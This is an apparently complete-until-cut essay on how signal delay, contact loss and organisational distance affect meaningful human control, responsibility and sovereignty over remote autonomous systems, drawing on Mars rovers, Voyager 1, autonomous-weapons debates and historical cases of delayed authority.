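# Sovereignty and Meaningful Human Control over Distant AI Systems

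## What is a remote autonomous system, and what does distance change?

A remote autonomous system is a machine that can act without further human input in a place where its operators are not present. Examples include Mars rovers, deep-space probes, uncrewed submarines under ice, drones that fly on after an opponent has jammed their radio links, and AI software running on a satellite or in another country's data centre. People give these machines their tasks but often cannot see what the machines are doing or reach them in time to change it. This raises the practical question of how to keep control of a distant machine, and the moral and political questions of who has final authority over it and who is accountable for what it does.

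On July 15, 2023, NASA's rover Perseverance was crossing a field of boulders on Mars when it detected a 35-centimetre rock, worked out a new path and drove round it. *Perseverance AutoNav Avoids a Boulder* (2023), from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), replays the manoeuvre using data from the rover. Engineers at JPL, the Californian centre that built Perseverance and operates it for NASA, could learn of the manoeuvre only afterwards, because a radio signal takes at least three minutes to get from Mars to Earth. A warning would take as long again to go back.

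Planners at JPL still laid out the general route from orbital images, and the rover's navigation software, AutoNav, chose the path between the rocks. According to JPL's *Autonomous Systems Help NASA’s Perseverance Do More Science on Mars* (2023), the straight-line route through the field measured 520 metres and the rover drove 759. Much of the extra distance came from detours round rocks that the orbital images did not show, so AutoNav, rather than anyone on Earth, chose a fair part of the path the rover took.

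NASA defines autonomy as the ability to "achieve goals while operating independently of external control", and *LLMSat* (Maranto, 2024), a thesis on spacecraft control, starts from this definition. NASA distinguishes autonomy from artificial intelligence, which an autonomous machine may or may not use, and from automation, on which autonomy often builds. Autonomy also comes in degrees. In 1997, the first Mars rover, Sojourner, had to stop every 13 centimetres to assess its surroundings. Spirit and Opportunity could drive half a metre between stops. Perseverance processes its images while it moves, and has driven 699.9 metres without a human reviewing the drive.

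### Signals and delays

To control a machine, an operator has to observe it, decide what to do, send a command and observe the effect. Engineers call this cycle a feedback loop. Distance lengthens the loop by delaying both the command and the observations that come back. The one-way delay is the time a signal takes to reach the machine, and the round-trip delay is the time until the sender can see the result. The one-way delay cannot be shorter than the distance divided by the speed of light, which is about 299,792 kilometres per second. Radio waves travel at this speed in space.

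| Where the machine is | Signal path, one way | One-way delay | Round-trip delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 km below the sea surface | 6 km | 0.00002 s | 0.00004 s |
| On Earth, reached through a geostationary satellite | 71,572 km | 0.24 s | 0.48 s |
| The Moon (average) | 384,400 km | 1.28 s | 2.56 s |
| Mars at its nearest | 54.6 million km | 3 min 2 s | 6 min 4 s |
| Mars at its farthest | 401 million km | 22 min 18 s | 44 min 35 s |
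| Voyager 1 on November 18, 2026 | 25.902 billion km | 24 h | 48 h |
| Proxima Centauri, the nearest star after the Sun | 40.15 trillion km | 4.24 years | 8.5 years |

NASA's *What Is a Light-Day?* gives the distances for the Moon, Voyager 1 and Proxima Centauri. A geostationary satellite is 35,786 kilometres above the equator, and a command has to travel up to it and back down, so its figure is doubled. All the delays are minimums, since equipment at either end adds further delay.

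Published figures for the one-way signal delay to Mars vary because the planet's distance from Earth varies. Dividing the distance by the speed of light, 299,792 kilometres per second, gives 182 seconds at the closest approach the orbits allow (54.6 million kilometres) and 1,338 seconds at the farthest point (401 million kilometres). NASA rounds this range to between three and 22 minutes. At the close approach of August 2003, Mars was about 55.8 million kilometres away and the delay was 186 seconds. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) gives the average distance as 225 million kilometres, which corresponds to a delay of twelve and a half minutes. The figure of twenty minutes that some writers use is correct when Mars is about 360 million kilometres away, well round towards the far side of the Sun.

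Voyager 1, a probe that NASA launched in 1977, is the most distant working machine. It passed one light-day from Earth in November and has receded by a few light-minutes at most since then. NASA could not confirm that it had passed the mark until the following day, as ABC News' *NASA's Voyager 1 phones home from an awe-inspiring one light-day away* (2026) noted. The delay matters more for repairs. Engineers generally wait to find out whether one command has worked before they send the next, according to Greenwood (2026), in *NASA Reveals What Happens When Voyager 1 Reaches Historic Distance*. Each exchange takes two days, so they can make about fifteen attempts a month. Fifteen exchanges with a machine on the Moon would take under a minute, not counting the operator's thinking time.

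A correction that arrives late is based on a state the machine is no longer in, and beyond a certain delay such corrections can make an error grow.

### Contact and bandwidth

The table's figure for the undersea vehicle is correct but almost useless, because the delay matters far less than the lack of contact. Seawater absorbs ordinary radio waves within metres, so operators mostly communicate by sound, which travels through water at about 1.5 kilometres per second. From six kilometres down, sound takes four seconds, three times as long as radio from the Moon. An acoustic link also carries little data, and no messages get through once the support ship moves out of range. Maranto mentions a harder case. A probe in the ocean beneath the ice of Jupiter's moon Europa or Saturn's moon Enceladus would have little or no communication with Earth for its entire mission.

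A contact window is a period when a machine and its operators can exchange signals. Windows close for many reasons. When Mars passes behind the Sun, the Sun disrupts radio signals between Mars and Earth. IFLScience reported that Perseverance stood still for about a month around the turn of 2026 because sending it commands was risky. Voyager 1 shares the large antennas of NASA's Deep Space Network with other missions, so its team listens at scheduled times. In October 2026, the network detected no signal at two scheduled contacts 24 hours apart. The signal returned a day later, before the team had sent any command to fix the fault, according to JPL's *NASA’s Voyager 1 Conserves Power, Resolves Brief Communications Pause* (2026).

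Bandwidth is the amount of data a link can carry per second. It limits how much of the machine's situation its operators can see, however long they are willing to wait. Perseverance builds a terrain model on board from its camera images, and only a selection of this data reaches Earth. One reason NASA uses autonomy, according to Maranto, is that a machine can sometimes make better decisions from the rich data on board than people can from the limited data it sends down.

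A remote system can stay in contact without sending usable data, as Voyager 1 recently did. On November 14, 2026, its team became aware that it had stopped sending science and engineering data, according to NASA's *Voyager 1 Engineers Analyze Data Issue, Ready to Confirm Light-day* (2026). The spacecraft was still transmitting a strong carrier signal, the radio wave onto which a transmitter encodes data, but the wave carried no data, according to Foust (2026) in *Light-day journey*. The engineers knew the signal delay to the second, but they had lost most of the "observe" step of their feedback loop. NASA was still diagnosing the problem on November 27. After a similar fault in November 2023, normal science operations did not resume until June 2024, according to Tangermann (2026) in *Voyager 1 Communication Fails Right as It Hits a Full Light-Day*.

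### In, on and off the loop

Three phrases from the debate over autonomous weapons describe how much control a human has over a machine's acts. A human is in the loop if the machine needs their approval for each act, on the loop if they can override its acts, and off the loop if they can neither approve nor override them after launch.

Distance decides which of these is possible, and a little arithmetic shows how. Suppose a machine's sensors first reveal a hazard *T* seconds before it does harm. The picture takes *d* seconds to reach the operators. They need *h* seconds to understand it and choose a response, and perhaps *w* seconds more until the next contact window opens. Their command then takes another *d* seconds to arrive. They can prevent the harm only if

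*T* > 2*d* + *h* + *w*.

Operators on Earth cannot respond in time to steer Perseverance around a rock. The rover checks possible paths about six metres ahead and, at its top speed of roughly 4.2 centimetres per second, covers that distance in about 143 seconds. A signal takes at least 364 seconds to travel to Earth and back. When Mars is at its farthest, the rover could travel 112 metres between sending a picture and receiving a reply, even if operators answered immediately. JPL therefore considers joystick driving impossible. According to JPL, its human drivers have traditionally planned a route as a series of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, and sent the whole plan at once.

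Yet those drivers are in the loop for the day's plan, because the rover has no destination until they send one, even though they are off the loop for each rock. Calling a whole system "human-on-the-loop" is therefore not very informative without naming the act and how long it takes, since a stop button that works in the control room may be useless for the acts that matter most.

Delay is only one reason operators hand decisions to automated systems. *Space AI*, a survey of the field (Wang, 2025), also points to uncertain surroundings, time-critical decisions and the scale of modern operations. Large satellite constellations in Earth orbit increasingly rely on automated collision avoidance, even though signals to and from them take only a fraction of a second.

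### Distance in space, in time and in law

Physical separation, the obvious kind of distance, delays signals and prevents anyone from physically repairing the machine. A NASA official told Foust that a diaphragm in one of Voyager's fuel tanks is breaking up and could eventually disable the thrusters that keep the antenna pointing at Earth. Technicians could replace the part if the spacecraft were on Earth.

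A second kind of distance is the time between an instruction and the act it governs. During Voyager 1's silence in October 2026, one group of thrusters went offline and the backups turned on. The spacecraft did this without an order that day, because engineers had programmed it in advance to make such a swap whenever its computers detected a problem, and to put itself in a stable state until people could work out what had happened. On a machine that old, a rule can take effect decades after it was written, when its author may have retired or died. The same gap can occur without physical distance, as when a program on a computer in the next room carries out an order that its owner gave last year and has since forgotten.

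The remaining kind of distance is legal or organisational, and it separates the people a system affects from the people who run it. When a hospital relies on an AI model in a foreign company's data centre, the signal delay is only a few hundredths of a second. But the hospital may have no right to inspect the model or to stop the company from changing it, and its patients have even less say. Voyager 1 is physically further away than any other human-made object, but it has little of this legal or organisational distance, because a single agency launched it and still runs it, and a mistake would harm almost nobody outside the project.

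Organisational distance can also arise within a space mission. On December 8 and 10, 2025, Perseverance made the first drives on another planet that an AI had planned. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* recounts how engineers at JPL used the company's Claude model to plot a route of about 400 metres through a field of rocks. JPL led the demonstration, so Anthropic did not take over the rover. But part of the reasoning behind the route came from a system that another organisation had trained, and JPL's engineers would have to check that reasoning from outside.

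### Control, authority and responsibility

In everyday speech, being "in charge" of a machine covers three things that distance tends to separate. Control is the power to shape what happens. Authority is the right to do so, and sovereignty is final authority, which no other party may rightfully override. Responsibility is being answerable for what happens.

Control, authority and responsibility can each exist without the other two. A small child who wanders into a control room and pushes a lever briefly has control, but has no authority and is not to blame for the result. Voyager's managers had full authority over their spacecraft during the October silence, but they could not restore the signal immediately, and it would be odd to hold them responsible for a thruster fault nobody could have foreseen. A manufacturer that sold a machine with a hidden defect years ago can no longer control the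 machine and has no right to try, but it is responsible when the defect causes an accident.

Before giving that last example, Matthias explains in *The responsibility gap* (2004) how responsibility normally passes from maker to operator. He argues that a machine's operating manual transfers control to the operator, because it specifies how the machine will behave and so lets the operator use it predictably. The operator is then responsible for the results as long as the machine behaves as specified, and the maker is responsible if it doesn't. For example, someone who burns down his house with an ordinary candle is to blame for the fire, unless the candle exploded, in which case its maker is.

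Matthias then imagines a NASA technician who steers a vehicle on Mars by remote control, in a sandstorm, with signals taking twenty minutes each way. The vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias holds that neither the technician nor anyone else is responsible, and that society bears the cost. He reasons that to be responsible, a person must know the particular facts surrounding the act and be able to choose freely among suitable alternatives in light of those facts. The delay undermines both conditions, because the technician sees the ground as it was twenty minutes ago and his commands take effect twenty minutes from now.

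In a second version, the vehicle steers itself and learns from experience which terrain is easy to cross, but it again falls into a hole. The operator gave no command that led to the fall. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the vehicle acted on experience it gathered after landing. Matthias sees a "responsibility gap" here, because nobody has enough control over a growing class of machine actions to be fairly held responsible for them.

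The verdict of "nobody" is too quick, at least for the first case, because it is based only on the moment of the fall, when the technician was helpless. Someone who knew about the delay had chosen to drive in a sandstorm when the vehicle could have stayed where it was, and the delay did not impair that choice. Matthias allows something similar in a note on another of his examples, a lift that learns its own schedule, where he says the maker might still be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning of their dangers. The learning rover is harder because its designers could foresee that it would make mistakes but not which ones. If people are to answer for such a machine, they must answer for decisions they made before it moved, and those decisions must have given them enough influence over its later conduct to count as meaningful human control. Under such control, a machine's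 acts respond to human reasons and people can fairly be held responsible for them.

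## When is human control over a machine meaningful?

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. In March 2013, a British defence minister told parliament that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". Article 36, a British organisation that works to prevent harm from weapons, replied a month later in *Killer Robots* (2013). It pointed to a 2011 doctrine note in which the Ministry of Defence described letting an uncrewed aircraft fire based on its own sensors as "only a small technical step". The ministry considered this lawful as long as the controlling system applied the laws of war correctly. If the minister's promise allowed for such an aircraft, it meant very little, so Article 36 asked the government to commit to *meaningful* human control over individual attacks.

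Under this proposal, the people who plan an attack need information about the target area, the likely effects and why the system suggested a particular target. A human must start the attack by a positive action, and those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. Article 36 noted that someone always sets some parameters for a weapon's mission, but held that this alone is not sufficient control. This standard is severe for the operators of a distant machine, who often can only set parameters.

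The paper came out on the day Article 36 hosted the London launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, according to its press release *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* (2013). *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, credits Article 36 with coining the phrase. The phrase had appeared at least once before, in an article on future warfare from about 2001, which Amoroso and Tamburrini mention in a note in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?* (2019).

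In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016), a briefing for UN talks in Geneva, the political scientist Heather Roff and Richard Moyes of Article 36 tried to spell out what meaningful human control requires. They ask for predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, timely human action with the potential for timely intervention, and accountability. They leave open how far away, in distance or time, a human may be from an act and still control it. "Timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days, depending on the technology and the harm it might do, and another machine may be the one to intervene. But a human has to start the machine while the information behind the decision is still relevant. A picture of an empty crater on Mars may stay relevant for a day, while a picture of a busy street may be out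 of date within ten seconds.

### Pressing the button

Suppose a computer controls a lamp, and an operator fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever the lamp lights up. The operator is in the loop, because the weapon cannot fire without him. But if the computer mistook a school bus for an army lorry, the lamp would still light up and he would press the button. The computer determines the outcome, and a wire could replace the operator without changing it. Article 36 (2015) used this kind of case to explain the word "meaningful" to members of parliament, and Roff and Moyes make it one of their two starting points. The other is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control.

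*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) describes several ways a person can be present and still lack control. They may have too little information or too few options. They may influence part of a process, but not the part that matters morally. They may also be unable to respond well in the situation, or misjudge what the system can do. Distance can limit information and options without anyone intending it. A low-bandwidth link may deliver only a label and a request for approval, and after a long delay, no useful options may remain.

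### Guidance control, tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use a theory of free will to explain what the man at the button lacks. In 1998, the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza asked when people are morally responsible for their everyday actions, even if the causes of those actions can be traced back to things outside them. They answered that a person needs "guidance control", which has two parts.

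Guidance control requires, in part, that the process leading to an action respond to reasons. In a broad enough range of situations, a strong reason to act differently would have led the person to do so. Someone with agoraphobia may see an injured stranger in the street, know that she ought to help, and still be unable to leave the house. No reason, however strong, would change her behaviour, so she lacks guidance control over staying indoors.

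The process must also be the person's own. She has to see that her decisions affect the world and that others may fairly praise or blame her for them, and she has to believe this on good evidence. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons very well, but the process is not her own because someone else put it there. Someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin is still responsible for the outcome, because she chose to use a random method.

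Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of the process through which people act. They turn each half of guidance control into a condition that the whole system of people and machines must meet.

Responsiveness to reasons becomes the tracking condition. They take the word from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a belief has to follow the facts and would have been different had the facts been different. Let *P* stand for "there are children at the target". A system tracks *P* if both of these statements hold:

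- If *P* were true, the system would register that *P*.
- If *P* were false, the system would not register that *P*.

A system under meaningful human control has to track the relevant human moral reasons as well as the facts, so that its behaviour would change if those reasons changed. A system can give correct answers without doing this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without error until someone noticed that it was detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. No real system tracks reasons and facts perfectly, and people have to decide how reliable it must be for each use.

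Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn ownership into the tracing condition. A drunk driver may be incapable of steering properly when he crashes, but we trace his responsibility back to his choice to drink, knowing that he would drive. The tracing condition extends this idea to groups of people and machines. At least one person among those who design, program, operate or deploy the system must be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold him or her to account for its effects. It is not enough for one person to understand the first and another the second. Users also have a duty to check beforehand that a system will let them do what they ought to do, and designers have a duty to make that check feasible.

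### One digger, near and far

A hypothetical digger on Mars heaps soil over a crewed base to shield it from radiation. Its software stops it for any obstacle more than a metre high, so it stops for a standing astronaut but not for one who has fallen over. At first, an operator inside the base watches the camera picture and can stop the digger within a second. When an astronaut falls in its path, the operator sees her and presses stop. The digger would have carried on if she had not been there. Together, the digger and its operator track the relevant fact, that she is in the way, and the relevant reason, to avoid hurting her. The tracing condition also holds, because the operator knows about the one-metre limit and knows that his colleagues would blame him for ignoring the picture.

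The crew then hands the digger over to an operator on Earth, twelve and a half minutes away by radio. If an astronaut falls now, no stop command can arrive for 25 minutes. Until then the digger behaves the same whether she is lying there or not, so it no longer tracks the fact that matters most. It also responds to reasons late. If mission control decides to postpone the work, the digger acts on the old decision until the new one arrives.

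The tracing condition can still be met after the move. The managers who approved the handover knew about the one-metre limit and the delay, and knew that they would have to answer for the result. This does not help the astronaut, but it means that her injury is more than bad luck. For tracing to fail as well, the people who understand the machine's limits would have to be different from those who accept responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a weapon whose programmers know its limits but assume that commanders will decide when to use it. The commanders accept that the decision is theirs but overestimate the weapon because they lack training, so nobody satisfies the tracing condition. Delay makes such a split more likely, since an operator who cannot experiment with a machine and see the result at once has fewer chances to learn where it fails.

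Delay made the digger fail the tracking condition only because the operator had been supplying a sensitivity that the digger lacked. Engineers could give the digger a sensor that detects a body on the ground, or let it run only while the whole crew is indoors. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept both kinds of remedy. They suggest, for example, that a self-driving car that cannot cope with cyclists might remain under control if it had its own lane. With the crew indoors, the digger could be under meaningful human control even while the operator on Earth slept.

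So they answer the question that Roff and Moyes left open by saying that there is no fixed maximum. In their view, control does not require someone to be close to the act in space or time. But they also argue that following today's NATO targeting procedures is not enough for a commander to keep control of an autonomous weapon. The commander would have to judge, among other things, whether the weapon can obey the law in that particular place and whether an enemy could take over its software, and requiring these judgments does not make a commander able to make them.

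### Near and far reasons

In 2019, Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio ranked human reasons by how close they are to a machine's behaviour. A driver's intention to brake is a near, or "proximal", reason, and her plan to be home by eight is further away. The designer's plan for the car and society's values are far, or "distal", reasons. Near reasons concern how a machine carries out a strategy, and far reasons concern why it has that strategy. Calvert (2025) has since made the scale part of a general framework in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*.

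A person's position on this scale is independent of their physical distance from the machine. Someone on Earth who steers a vehicle on the Moon with a joystick acts on near reasons, while a legislator standing beside a self-driving car influences it through far ones. Tracking depends only on whether the machine responds to a person's reasons, so an absent person can have more control than one who is present. For example, the engineer who set the digger's limit at one metre determined, perhaps years earlier, what it would do when it met a fallen astronaut, while a crew member standing next to it without a stop button has no influence.

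But an engineer who has shaped a machine does not necessarily still control it. Suppose the engineer later decides that the limit should be 20 centimetres. The digger responds to her new reason only if she can send it an update, which Calvert calls "explicit distal updating". Otherwise, it follows the reasons she had when she last changed its software. This may be good enough where little changes. Voyager 1's automatic thruster swap still worked decades after launch, but the engineers who programmed it did not have to plan for people walking nearby.

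### Who takes the blame

In 2007, the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that autonomous weapons open a responsibility gap like the one Matthias had found in learning machines. If such a weapon commits a war crime, the programmer may have warned of its limits, the commander could not foresee its choice, and punishing the machine makes no sense. Sparrow concluded that it is wrong to use these weapons, because fighting a war justly requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths. Amoroso and Tamburrini describe the same problem in criminal law, where prosecutors have to prove a mental element such as intent, knowledge or recklessness. Everyone from the software engineer to the commander can say that their role was small and the machine was unpredictable, so there could be nobody to convict for an act that would be a crime if a soldier did it.

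People can also be blamed for events they had no real control over. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and its makers. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, where a relief valve stuck open and much of the blame fell on the operators. A lamp on their panel had gone out, but this meant only that the valve had received the signal to close.

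The operator of a distant machine is an obvious candidate for this role. Her name is in the log beside the approval, but the picture she approved was many minutes old. Read literally, the tracing condition does not protect her. It requires someone who understands the machine and expects to answer for it, and she may do both without being able to change the outcome. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that tracing requires people capable of preventing harm, and Calvert's restatement includes the ability to act. That ability should be part of the condition itself. When the delay leaves her no time to act, we should look for the responsible person among those who chose to run the machine with that delay, as in Matthias's sandstorm.

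The philosopher Miller (2025) replies to the responsibility gap with an account of collective responsibility. In his example, a soldier reports a man who seems to be burying a bomb, analysts confirm the report from drone footage, a commander gives the order and an operator fires. Each acts in the belief that together they will achieve a shared end, so Miller holds each of them jointly responsible for the killing, however small their part. People who deploy a weapon that they know, or should know, is unpredictable also share responsibility for the harm it causes. Miller adds that institutions can close remaining gaps by redesigning jobs so that particular people have particular duties.

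This works well against the excuse that "I only did my part", but less well over organisational distance. A programmer who wrote navigation software for one company, years before another company put it into a weapon, shared no goal with the crew that launched it. Redesigning jobs might give that programmer, or his employer, a duty to follow what happens to the software. It might equally create a new crumple zone, if an institution assigns the duty to someone without the means to fulfil it. Miller guards against this by requiring both the job and the technology to allow people to exercise moral judgment.

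### Rules and principles

Amoroso, a lawyer, and Tamburrini, a philosopher, doubt that one formula can fit every weapon. They want human control to stop a malfunction from harming civilians, make it possible to hold someone accountable, and ensure that a moral agent makes decisions about people's lives. To decide how much control this requires, they use "if-then" rules. The "if" part covers the weapon's mission, where it operates and how it works, and the "then" part assigns one of five levels of control, adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. The definition of each level determines what the communication link must provide.

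| Level | Division of work | When Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow it | What it demands of the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | A human selects the target and starts the attack | By default | A current picture and a command for each attack |
| L2 | A program suggests targets and a human chooses | By default | The same |
| L3 | A program selects and a human must approve | Targets that humans chose in advance, or places without civilians, such as the high seas | One exchange before each attack |
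| L4 | A program selects and attacks, and a human can stop it | Defence against incoming rockets and shells | An exchange faster than the attack |
| L5 | No human takes part after activation | Never | None |

States would have to agree on every exception to the default. Features that make a weapon less predictable, such as learning, swarming or loitering in search of a target, would move the weapon back towards L1 and L2.

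Moving from L3 to L4 loosens human control but requires a faster link. If an opponent jams the signal, an L3 weapon holds its fire because it needs approval, while an L4 weapon, which needs only the absence of a veto, carries on and in effect operates at L5. UNIDIR asked in 2014 how meaningful human control could work once a link is lost or jammed. Requiring approval is one answer, but it makes the weapon useless just when its autonomy would be most valuable to the people who launched it.

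Amoroso and Tamburrini allow some attacks that look like L5. If an operator identifies a particular line of tanks and fires a salvo of missiles that divide the tanks among themselves, they count the attack as L1, because the human has already decided what the missiles will destroy. They do not count it as L1 when the British Brimstone missile searches a designated area for its own targets. In 2007, the Royal Air Force asked for a version with human target selection, after its rules of engagement in Afghanistan had prohibited the purely autonomous one.

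Calvert, a transport researcher at Delft, wants a framework that works for cars, surgical robots and any other autonomous system. He derives nine principles from the literature, including tracking and tracing, the distinction between near and far reasons, updates from designers and from experience, a clear division of work between human and machine, the involvement of everyone with a stake in the system, and redundancy. His framework then maps who can influence the machine, from the user through designers and trainers to regulators and society. A remote supervisor is on the border between near and far, and may serve as a backup if the user and the machine are about to lose control.

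An inspector could use Amoroso and Tamburrini's rules to declare a weapon illegal, but the rules don't cover a digger or a hospital's software. Calvert's principles apply to both, and applying them would show that the engineer behind the one-metre limit belongs in the chain of control. But they set no threshold that a machine could fail, and Calvert concedes that tracking is hard to capture in the framework. His backup also needs care at a distance, because a remote supervisor who depends on the same radio link as the operator loses contact when the operator does.

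### Is it the right phrase?

Critics have called the term "meaningful human control" vague from the start. UNIDIR describes "meaningful" as inherently subjective and says people disagree about whether the control is over the weapon, its critical functions or each attack. Miller finds another ambiguity, since "meaningful" control may be control that works or control that leads to morally right actions. Defenders reply that the vagueness helped. Roff and Moyes regard the word as a sign that governments still have to agree on a definition, and UNIDIR notes that the laws of war already contain undefined terms such as "unnecessary suffering".

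That defence suits diplomats better than engineers, who need to know whether a 25-minute round trip is acceptable. Tracking and tracing help answer this by breaking a vague question into several precise ones, such as whether the digger would stop if someone were lying in front of it. The definition also resolves Miller's ambiguity. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it and is therefore guilty.

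The United States prefers the word "judgment" to "control". A 2012 Pentagon directive requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Judgment suits distant machines in one respect, since people can exercise it before launch without pretending that they can intervene afterwards. But UNIDIR considers it the more passive term, and judgment may have no effect. The Mars operator can see the fallen astronaut in the picture and judge correctly that the digger should stop, but her judgment comes twelve and a half minutes too late. The man at the button has the opposite problem, because his action takes effect but involves no judgment. "Control" is the better word as long as it includes judgment, because an operator with no power over the machine could meet a standard that required only judgment.

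A harder objection is that the theory does not settle whose reasons a machine should track. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would decide this case by case. They suggest that a self-driving car should follow the traffic rules set by a public authority rather than one driver's peculiar reading of them, but this works because everyone on the road already accepts the authority. In the earlier example, a hospital relies on an AI model in a foreign company's data centre. The model may respond to the company's reasons, and the company's engineers may understand it and accept responsibility for it. If those are the reasons that count, the model is under meaningful human control even when the hospital objects to everything it does. Anyone who says the hospital's reasons should count instead must first establish that the hospital, or its state, has the authority to decide.

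## What does it take to remain sovereign over a distant agent?

The hospital's objection to the foreign company's model is about who has authority, and it holds however well the company controls the model. Since the sixteenth century, political philosophers have argued over who has final authority in a state and how much power a ruler can delegate without losing it. This was a practical matter for sixteenth-century rulers, whose governors and merchants were often months away by ship.

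### Power on loan

In *Six Books of the Commonwealth* (1576), the French jurist Jean Bodin gave the classic definition of sovereignty as the absolute and perpetual power of a commonwealth. A Roman dictator had almost unlimited power for up to six months, but Bodin said he was not sovereign, because he held the power on trust and had to give it back. The same is true of a king's lieutenant in a far province. However much power a ruler lends, he keeps more as long as he can take it back.

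Bodin also lists powers that a ruler cannot share and remain supreme, among them making law, deciding on war and peace, and hearing final appeals. A king who lets a subject hold these powers as an equal is no longer that subject's sovereign. Whether delegation becomes surrender therefore depends on which powers the king gives away and whether he does so permanently, not on the size of the task. He can entrust a whole province to a governor for ten years and stay sovereign over it, but if he permanently gives away the right to hear final appeals in a single town, he loses sovereignty there.

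Jean-Jacques Rousseau adds in *The Social Contract* (1762) that the sovereign, by which he means the people as a whole, can transmit its power but not its will. It may want today what a particular man wants, but it cannot promise to want whatever he wants tomorrow. Machines that run on old instructions raise the same difficulty, as the Martian digger did when its engineer changed her mind about the one-metre limit.

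Rousseau allows that officials' commands can pass for the people's will in one case, when the people are free to oppose them but stay silent. But silence is a sign of consent only if the people know about the command. If a governor's decree takes seven months to reach the capital, silence there during those months isn't a sign of consent, and any objection takes another seven months to reach the governor.

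Power therefore remains delegated as long as the person who lent it can take it back and can learn enough about its use to know whether to do so. A hospital may have the right to cancel its contract with an AI company at a month's notice, but that right loses most of its usefulness if the hospital has dismissed the staff who used to do the work and cannot tell when the company changes the model.

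### Authority that arrives late

Thomas Hobbes tied authority much more closely to force. In *Leviathan* (1651), he wrote that subjects' obligation to their sovereign lasts "as long, and no longer, than the power lasteth" by which he can protect them. Hobbes must mean a general ability to protect, since otherwise every robbery that the police failed to prevent would dissolve the state. But a distant ruler's ability to protect is most doubtful in an emergency, when help would have to arrive quickly.

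A British fleet reached Manila in September 1762, before the Spanish garrison had heard that Britain and Spain were at war. The city surrendered in October, and diplomats in Paris signed a peace the following February without knowing it had fallen. By Hobbes's rule, the inhabitants owed Spain nothing once it could no longer protect them. Some acted accordingly, including Diego Silang, who led a revolt in the north of the island and sought British support. But Simón de Anda, a judge of Manila's high court, set up a government in the provinces in the king's name, and the British handed the city back in 1764. Spanish authority had survived a year and a half without the power to protect because enough people kept treating it as valid.

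In his 1999 book Sovereignty, the political scientist Stephen Krasner separates four things that people call sovereignty. International legal sovereignty is recognition by other states. Westphalian sovereignty, named after the peace of 1648, is the exclusion of outsiders from a state's own structures of authority. Domestic sovereignty is how a state organises authority at home and how well it controls what happens there. Interdependence sovereignty is control over what crosses its borders. A state can have some of these without the others. Outsiders governed Manila after Spain lost control of the city, but other states still recognised Spain as a sovereign power with which they could make treaties about such places. Delay weakens control first, and other states can go on recognising a sovereign long after it has lost control.

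So authority that nobody can enforce in time may still be authority if people accept it and expect it to be enforced eventually, but it cannot prevent anything in the meantime.

### New Orleans, January 1815

British and American negotiators signed a treaty in Ghent on December 24, 1814, to end the War of 1812. Under its first article, fighting would stop only once both governments had ratified it. The Prince Regent ratified it for Britain within days, but the document then had to cross the Atlantic before the United States could ratify it.

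On January 8, 1815, British troops attacked Andrew Jackson's lines outside New Orleans and lost about 2,000 men, killed, wounded or captured. The Treaty of Ghent reached Washington on February 14. The Senate approved it and President Madison ratified it on February 16, 54 days after the signing and 39 days after the battle.

The war had not ended when this battle was fought, though people often say it had. Neither general was defying his government, and news that the treaty had been signed would not have obliged either of them to stop. The delay did harm by holding up ratification, which would have obliged them. With a telegraph, Madison could have had the text on Christmas Day and might have ratified it before the attack.

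The negotiators knew about the problem and addressed it in the second article, which dealt with captured ships. Captains had to return any vessel taken off most of the North American coast more than 12 days after ratification. The limit was 30 days in the rest of the North Atlantic and up to 120 days in the remotest waters. Peace at sea thus took effect in each region roughly when the news could get there. These limits did not prevent a fight near Java on June 30, when the American sloop *Peacock* met a British brig. The British told the American captain that the war was over, but he suspected a trick, demanded that they lower their flag, and opened fire when they refused. A distant commander has to believe an order as well as receive it in time, and one who has heard nothing from home for months has little to check it against.

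### Why agents stray

Economists call the general difficulty the principal-agent problem. A principal gives a task to an agent who knows more about the work and has his own interests. According to Fassotte (2022), in *Information Management across a Dispersed Geography*, the principal cannot always observe how much care the agent takes, and the agent may gain by taking less. But principals hire agents largely because of what the agents know, so a principal who insisted on knowing everything first would have no use for one. The American Interest's *principled agents* (2013) notes that agents are often the engineers, doctors and economists, and are closer to local conditions.

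Fassotte studied the letters exchanged from 1647 to 1650 among the Dutch East India Company's post at Surat in India, its Asian headquarters at Batavia (now Jakarta) and its directors in the Netherlands. Batavia was both the directors' agent and Surat's principal. The company spent heavily on information that helped it trade, but its employees reported what suited them when they could, and Fassotte finds no clear sign that the letters kept them in check.

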